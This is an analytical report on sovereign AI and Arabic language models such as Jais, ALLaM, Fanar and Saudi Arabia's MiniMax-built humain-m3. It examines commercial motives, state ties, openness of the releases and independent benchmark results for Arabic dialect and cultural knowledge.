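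A small country that rents access to an Emirati model running in Abu Dhabi has swapped an American supplier for an Emirati one and is not obviously more sovereign. It may have two governments to worry about, since Washington controls the supply of chips to Abu Dhabi. The UAE's wars and budget decisions could also disrupt its service. In discussing how the war might change the UAE's strategy of offering computing power abroad, DW mentions that a planned $1 billion data centre in Kenya was called off in May 2026.

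The best reply is that the country can download the model's weights and run and retrain it at home, rather than rent access to it. If the country fell out with the UAE, it would lose future versions but keep the one it had. It would need engineers and computers, and its copy would fall behind newer models unless it kept working on it. Even so, it would have real control over the model, which is what Al Olama promises when he talks about a model others can "build on top of".

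The same reply works for Llama, Qwen or any other model with open weights and a suitable licence. The country becomes more sovereign because the release is open, wherever the model comes from. An Emirati model still gives small countries another supplier, which helps them bargain. MBZUAI has also made models for particular countries, including Nanda for India and Sherkala for Kazakhstan, and released both as open resources. A government that lacks the staff to adapt a general model may get more from one of these than from a larger American model.

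### Who gains from sovereign AI?

Huang has a financial interest in the theory that Al Olama endorsed, because Nvidia sells more chips if every country trains its own model. Caulfield reports that a Dubai company announced a data centre with Nvidia on the day of the conversation. When Al Olama asked what the leader of a developing country should do, Huang recommended building infrastructure and said "it's not that costly, it is also not that hard".

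Huang's interest is a good reason to check his claim about cost with someone who isn't selling the equipment, but his argument could still be right, since a country might need its own model and Nvidia might profit from it. He was partly right about cost. Jais's developers trained a useful Arabic model on 16 machines, but keeping up with the leading laboratories is very expensive. He also didn't mention that his advice makes a country dependent on its chip supplier. In the same talk he called Nvidia's chips "the only platform that's available to everybody on any platform", which should concern a country that wants a choice of suppliers.

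The claim that the UAE's offer "does not look for profit" fits MBZUAI, a university that gives its models away, better than it fits G42, a multibillion-dollar group with Microsoft as a large outside investor. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, says the UAE could become an exporter of intelligence rather than energy (Abigael (2026), in *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*), which suggests a commercial aim, since countries generally sell the energy they export. EnterpriseAM says the group has prioritised its data-centre business and its investments in companies such as OpenAI and xAI.

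A company can give a model away and make its money elsewhere. Combs (2026), in *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*, reported that Xiao called open models at the leading edge "essential" when G42 joined the alliance. Free weights may bring customers to G42's paid data centres. Al Olama's claim is therefore believable for the models but not for the whole business around them.

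A foreign government may worry less about G42's profits than about its ties to the Emirati state. In 2024 the chairman of G42 was Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. A state can give up profit to gain influence, and a ministry that sent sensitive questions to G42's computers would have to trust the Emirati security establishment. It would have much less to fear if it ran downloaded weights on its own machines, although it would still want to test the model for hidden flaws.

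### Saudi Arabia's agreement with MiniMax

Saudi Arabia took another route in September 2026, when Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, released humain-m3, an Arabic model it had commissioned from the Chinese company MiniMax. The model has 428 billion parameters and is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token. It is based on MiniMax's own M3 family and was trained further on more than one trillion tokens of Arabic, compared with just over 600 billion for Jais 2. It averaged 89.37% on seven Arabic benchmarks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Yicai Global's *Saudi Tech Firm Launches World’s First Arabic LLM Built on China’s MiniMax-M3* (2026). The article wrongly calls it the first large language model designed specifically for Arabic, since Jais came out three years earlier.

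A year earlier, HUMAIN (2025) had described a chatbot built on ALLaM, its own Arabic model, as "a defining step in sovereign AI". It still develops ALLaM and also works with the French company Mistral AI. Middle East AI News (2026) explains that HUMAIN wants to be able to swap models while keeping the same computers, data and security arrangements. If one supplier became difficult to work with, customers could switch to another without rebuilding their systems.

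In exchange for this flexibility, Humain has less control over how the new model is made. MiniMax delivered humain-m3, and Humain plans to release the weights under MiniMax's licence after further safety work. Until then, outsiders can use the model only through Humain's platform. The Jais developers know how to train an Arabic model from scratch and can do it again if they have the chips. Humain has some of that knowledge from ALLaM, but it bought humain-m3 from abroad.

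Chen Jing, a Chinese technology analyst, told Liu that open base models allow latecomers to build "sovereign models at a manageable cost". Chen was promoting Chinese technology in a Chinese state newspaper, as Huang was promoting Nvidia's in Dubai. But Chen's argument holds if the licence lets the Saudis run and retrain the model freely.

Saudi Arabia is also pursuing large partnerships with American companies, as Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) notes. It has kept the option of working with both Chinese and American companies, which the UAE mostly gave up when it aligned itself with Washington. Once Humain releases the weights, other countries will be able to fine-tune and build on humain-m3, much as Al Olama proposed in January. The UAE will then have to persuade them that its own models offer better Arabic or better terms.

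## How Jais and other Arabic models were received and tested

### Claims and press coverage

The makers of Jais have claimed since its first release that it offers the best Arabic. In their standard instructions to the 2023 chat model, they called it "the world's most advanced Arabic large language model" and wrote that it outperformed all existing Arabic models "by a sizable margin".

The scores on the model's own page, Inception42's *Jais-13b-chat*, support the narrower claim that Jais was probably the best open model for Arabic in August 2023, when it had weak competition. Jais averaged 48.4% on 11 Arabic tests, ahead of 42.9% for BLOOMz, a multilingual model about half its size, and 38.1% for the same-sized chat version of Llama 2. The only two specifically Arabic models in the comparison, AraBART and AraT5, were roughly 90 and 60 times smaller than Jais. On an Arabic version of MMLU,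 Jais scored 34%, where guessing would give 25%.

According to The National (2023), the companies also said Jais captured the nuances of various Arabic dialects, making it "more accurate and contextually relevant than other models". Jais's page lists only Modern Standard Arabic and English, and warns users not to assume the model is equally good at other dialects.

Much of the favourable coverage came from outlets with ties to the Emirati state. The National belongs to a media group owned by Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, the country's vice-president. Its August 2026 editorial on AI and language praised Jais and Falcon Arabic as projects of "transnational import". In 2024 the Abu Dhabi Media Office, a government office, published a statement by Inception's chief executive that Jais was created "to preserve Arabic heritage, culture, and language" (*G42 launches JAIS 70B and 20 other AI models*).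 Reuters covered the launch more plainly, reporting that the group took on the project partly because few large models were bilingual (republished in Pakistan by The Express Tribune as *UAE's G42 launches open source Arabic language AI model*, 2023).

### Who uses it?

The launch announcement said that seven organisations "will start utilizing" Jais. MBZUAI named them as the two federal ministries, Abu Dhabi's health department, the oil company ADNOC, Etihad Airways, First Abu Dhabi Bank and the telecoms group e&. A week later the four companies were only due to meet G42 "to explore ways to deploy" the model, according to The Circuit's *Abu Dhabi is racing to make homegrown generative AI tools in Arabic*. None of the seven appears to have published an account of what it did with Jais or said whether it still uses the model.

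Hugging Face publishes download counts, and those for Jais are low. The 2023 chat model had 310 downloads in a month around August 2026. The smaller Jais 2 had 13,406 at about the same time, according to Inception42's *Jais 2 8B Chat*. The larger one had 2,009 in a month around March 2026, and its *Jais 2* page listed none of the site's partner companies as offering to run it for customers. Alibaba's open models averaged about 500 million downloads a month, by the Bloomberg count mentioned earlier. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a ministry can download a model once and serve thousands of people with it, while an automated system may fetch the same files every day, but these distortions are unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

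The developers also offer Jais 2 as a chat app on the web and on phones. They do not seem to have published user numbers for it.

Seraj, an Arabic model for governments and companies that Inception42 and Microsoft launched in July 2026, may be better evidence of demand. They made it by giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 further training on Arabic text. Inception42's chief executive, Ashish Koshy, said in *Inception42 launches Seraj to advance Arabic AI for government, enterprise applications* (2026), an article in the state-owned newspaper Aletihad, that organisations in the region had "been forced to choose between global AI capability and meaningful Arabic performance". Inception42 hosts the Jais models, yet seven months after the release of Jais 2 it was telling customers that Arabic-first models had left them with a bad choice. One reason may be that Jais 2 handles at most 8,192 tokens at a time,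 which is too few for a long contract or court file.

### The main rivals

Jais competes with other Arabic models developed in Abu Dhabi. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre there, released Falcon Arabic in May 2025 and Falcon-H1 Arabic in January 2026.

ALLaM began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority, whose researchers described it in a 2024 paper. HUMAIN, which now develops the model, put a version with 34 billion parameters into its chatbot in August 2025.

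Qatar's Fanar came out in December 2024. The Qatar Computing Research Institute, part of Hamad Bin Khalifa University, built it with government partners. According to Darwish, the team trained it on more than half a trillion Arabic words and kept its models to seven and nine billion parameters because it had limited computing power.

### The developers' own results for Jais 2

The larger Jais 2 averaged 79.4% on six sets of multiple-choice questions in Arabic, compared with 74.2% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 73.0% for Falcon-H1 34B. The smaller Jais 2 averaged 72.4%, nine points more than the 70-billion-parameter Jais of 2024.

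Much of the lead over Llama comes from two of the six benchmarks, ArabicMMLU and MadinahQA, both made at MBZUAI. Without them, the lead shrinks from about five points to about one. This isn't necessarily improper, since MadinahQA tests Arabic grammar and an Arabic-centric model ought to do well at it. The choice of models for comparison also matters. *Jais 2* appeared in August 2026, but its comparison is mostly with models from 2024 and 2025, and it includes the general Falcon-H1, not Falcon-H1 Arabic.

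On four tests of Arab culture, Jais 2 averaged 69.6% and Qwen2.5 72B, a general model from Alibaba, 68.6%. One point is a small return on so much deliberate cultural training, although the developers did use much less text overall than the makers of comparable models. Results on particular subjects varied widely:

| Subject | Jais 2 70B | Best other open model |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting dreams | 85.4% | 62.9% (ALLaM 7B) |
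| Analysing poetry | 69.0% | 61.5% (Qwen2.5 72B) |
| Islamic inheritance law | 39.1% | 54.6% (Qwen2.5 72B) |
| Whether food meets religious rules | 50.0% | 82.6% (Gemma 3 27B) |

Preslav Nakov, an MBZUAI professor who worked on Jais, singled out poetry, saying in Khaleej Times' *UAE launches largest Arabic AI model; here's what Jais 2 can do* that "Western models simply do not have enough exposure" to interpret its symbolism. Jais 2 leads on poetry, but the test asks for things like a poem's metre, rhyme, era and author, which is not the same as understanding its symbols. The results in the two bottom rows are more worrying because many buyers would expect an Arabic model to be strongest on religious questions.

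The paper also overstates its translation results. It says the larger Jais 2 was the best open model in all four comparisons, but its own figures show otherwise. One comparison uses BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one, to score translations of MADAR, a collection of sentences in several dialects. Jais 2 averaged about 12.5 out of 100, while Yehia, an open model with a tenth of the parameters, averaged 14.2 and GPT-5 19.2. In another, on translation into dialects, Llama 3.1 70B beat Jais 2 by 25.2 to 19.7.

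Despite its low average, Jais 2 outscored GPT-5 when translating from English into Levantine (20.0 to 10.5) and Moroccan (13.7 to 8.4). But it scored only 18.3 to GPT-5's 48.9 when translating into English from Saudi Arabic, the tested dialect nearest to Emirati. From English into standard Arabic, Jais 2 scored 2.0, probably because it wrote in the wrong variety or format.

### ArabCulture-Dialogue

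ArabCulture-Dialogue is a better guide because it tests Jais and its rivals on the same conversations as two leading global models. Al Kautsar, Almheiri and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues*, built it from an existing set of questions about everyday customs in 13 Arab countries. An OpenAI model drafted a short conversation for each question, with three possible replies, only one of which fitted the local custom. Twenty-six native speakers rewrote the drafts and removed hints that gave away the answer. They then translated each conversation into their own dialect and edited the three replies to be similar in length and tone. This produced 3,471 conversations, each in standard Arabic and in dialect.

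The models had three tasks: pick the right reply, translate between standard Arabic and dialect, and continue a conversation in a named country's dialect. The researchers tested two versions of Jais: the 7-billion-parameter model adapted from Llama 2 and the smaller Jais 2.

| Model | Right reply, standard Arabic | Right reply, dialect | Wrote in the requested dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 94.8% | 45.4% |
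| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.2% | 93.9% | 50.5% |
| Hala 9B | 77.9% | 73.3% | 1.6% |
| Jais 2 8B | 74.0% | 71.0% | 20.8% |
| Jais adapted 7B | 55.4% | 49.8% | 2.2% |
| ALLaM 7B | 41.8% | 39.8% | 36.3% |
| Fanar 9B | 39.1% | 35.0% | 3.8% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | n/a |

The summary in Middle East AI News lists Jais among the Arabic-centric models tested and says that small ones struggled most, some "nearing random guessing on dialect tasks". Jais was not among them. The models that came close to guessing were Fanar, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B and a small Arabic model from the Canadian company Cohere, and they did so on the multiple-choice questions in both standard Arabic and dialect.

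Those low scores may partly reflect the test method. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the three replies instead of asking it to write an answer, which may put some models at a disadvantage. When the prompt named the region and country, Fanar's score in standard Arabic rose from 39.1% to 61.8%, so it had presumably already learned many of the customs.

In the third task, Jais 2 used the requested dialect about a fifth of the time, ten times as often as the older Jais but well behind ALLaM, a slightly smaller model. The researchers checked the replies with GlotLID, a language-identification program that makes mistakes. When they asked for standard Arabic, it accepted only 76% of Gemini's replies and 72% of GPT-5's, though both models write standard Arabic very well. Gemini and GPT-5's true success rate in dialect could therefore be higher than half.

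The quality ratings need even more caution because they came from GPT-5. It rated its own translations into dialect 4.53 out of 5 and the native speakers' versions 3.86. The gap probably reflects a bias toward its own style, though its Tunisian translations may also have been better. A manual check of some ratings found adequate agreement, with some variation.

The detailed results for Emirati are more mixed than press coverage, which called it one of the hardest dialects. In standard Arabic, Hala correctly answered 66% of questions about customs specific to the UAE, compared with 88% of those about Jordan. But when translating from standard Arabic, GPT-5 came closer to the human version in Emirati than in any other dialect except Egyptian. The models seem to lack knowledge of Emirati customs more than Emirati words, which supports Al Olama's worry about how they describe the country.

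Nine of the paper's 16 authors also worked on Jais 2. They had a reason to make Jais look good but still published results that put it 20 points behind GPT-5, so I would trust the finding. It applies only to small models, though. Al Kautsar and colleagues did not test the larger Jais 2, which should do better, since the developers measured 80.9% for it and 52.4% for the smaller model on the original questions about customs.

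### Stanford's leaderboards

Researchers at Stanford run two Arabic leaderboards, but neither shows clearly how well current Jais models perform. The first, from December 2025, uses seven sets of mostly exam-style questions. Open-weight models trained specifically for Arabic did worse on it than general ones, though Stanford CRFM suggested that their age might explain this. The Jais models tested were from 2024, according to Middle East AI News' *Stanford CRFM collabs with Arabic AI for HELM Arabic leaderboard*. The team later found that a bug had left out passages that some questions depended on, and corrected the scores in June 2026.

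The second leaderboard covers business writing, finance and UAE law. In *HELM Arabic Enterprise*, Mai, Taleb and Elhagry (2026) again found that general models beat the open Arabic ones, including Jais, and suggested that the Arabic models' age might be the reason. They do not say which version of Jais they tested. The best general open model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, averaged 0.738 out of 1. A closed model from Arabic.AI came top of both leaderboards. The company helped build them, which is a conflict of interest, though anyone can inspect the models' answers.

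In the legal tests, the best score was 0.99 with the relevant statute in the prompt and 0.495 without it. A ministry would probably gain more from a good system for finding the right law than from switching models.

Two smaller tests were more favorable to Arabic models but used too few prompts to prove much. *Technical vs Cultural* used 45 prompts and found Fanar and Falcon 3 competitive with Claude, GPT-5 and Llama on cultural context and language, but not on mathematics. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* tested Saudi Arabia's chatbot on 23 prompts, running each five times. Three AI judges gave it 4.74 out of 5 for standard Arabic and 4.21 for dialect. Independent results for Jais 3 do not appear to be out yet.

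### Is Jais open source?

Inception says it released the first chat model under "a full open source license". The licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone use, change and sell the model. But people usually take "open source" to mean that they can see how something was made and make it again, which would require the training data and code as well as the weights.

OSAI Index's *Jais*, an entry in a catalogue that rates AI models on 14 aspects of openness, shows some of the limits to the openness of the 70-billion-parameter version from 2024. Users had to accept a consent form to get the weights, and the base model was Meta's Llama 2, whose licence restricts its use. It is therefore not obvious that Inception could offer an adapted version under freer terms. Jais 2 avoids that problem because it was trained from scratch, although users of the larger model still had to share their contact details.

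The developers now mostly describe Jais as "open weights", which is accurate. A ministry that wants to run Jais on its own machines needs only the weights, but a researcher needs more to find out why Jais 2 does badly on religious food rules or whether its training text included test questions. MBZUAI published its data and methods for K2-V2, so it could do the same for Jais if its partners agreed.

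### Are there too many Arabic models?

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar each have at least one national model, and Abu Dhabi has two model families. Critics can fairly ask why the countries do not pool their text, money and engineers. Darwish names scarce text and costly training as the main obstacles, and calls for partnerships to share resources and expertise.

The money is the weaker part of this complaint. Darwish estimates that training a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion words takes more than 220 Nvidia H100 chips for over a month. If a chip rents for $2 to $3 an hour, a month costs roughly $300,000 to $500,000. The computing required grows with both parameters and text, so a model like the larger Jais 2 would need about 20 times as much, or $6 million to $10 million. Staff, data and failed attempts add to that. Gulf governments can easily afford this, though most Arab universities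 could not.

Text is a bigger problem, but pooling it might not help much. The teams have all collected Arabic from the web, so their collections probably overlap heavily. Material that is not online would help more. The National's editorial cites Saudi and Qatari academics who found that much Arabic knowledge "remains undigitised". Each country is best placed to digitise its own archives and record its own dialects, and could then share the results.

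The rival teams behind ALLaM and Jais 2 could learn from each other's methods, since ALLaM is better at writing dialect but much worse at choosing a fitting reply. They already share tests. Nakov says others now use the Jais team's questions, drawn from educational materials across the Arab world, as a reference point (Ghaith (2026), in *UAE's Jais Arabic large language models teaching AI to understand cultural context*). Sharing dialect recordings would be a sensible next step.

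### Do general models make Jais unnecessary?

GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right reply about 94% of the time, and their makers have since replaced both with stronger models. On this evidence, a leading general model is the better choice for someone who just wants good answers in Arabic.

Supporters of Arabic models have three main replies. The first is local control, which is a reason to choose Jais over GPT-5 but not over other open-weight models such as Gemma 4 and Qwen.

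The second is cost, because Jais needs fewer tokens per Arabic word than models tuned to English, though wordy answers may offset some of that saving. On AraGen, a set of 279 questions with answers scored by an AI judge, the larger Jais 2 beat Llama 3.3 by 71 to 61 overall but scored 25 out of 100 for conciseness, against Llama's 35. Comparing the price of whole answers is therefore more useful to a buyer than comparing the price per token.

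The third reply, that local teams have dialect data others lack, is the strongest. Jais 2's Levantine and Moroccan translations show that such data can let an open model beat GPT-5 at particular tasks. But the data can also improve a general-purpose model, which is how Inception42 and Microsoft describe Seraj. Jais 3 also started from a general-purpose model.
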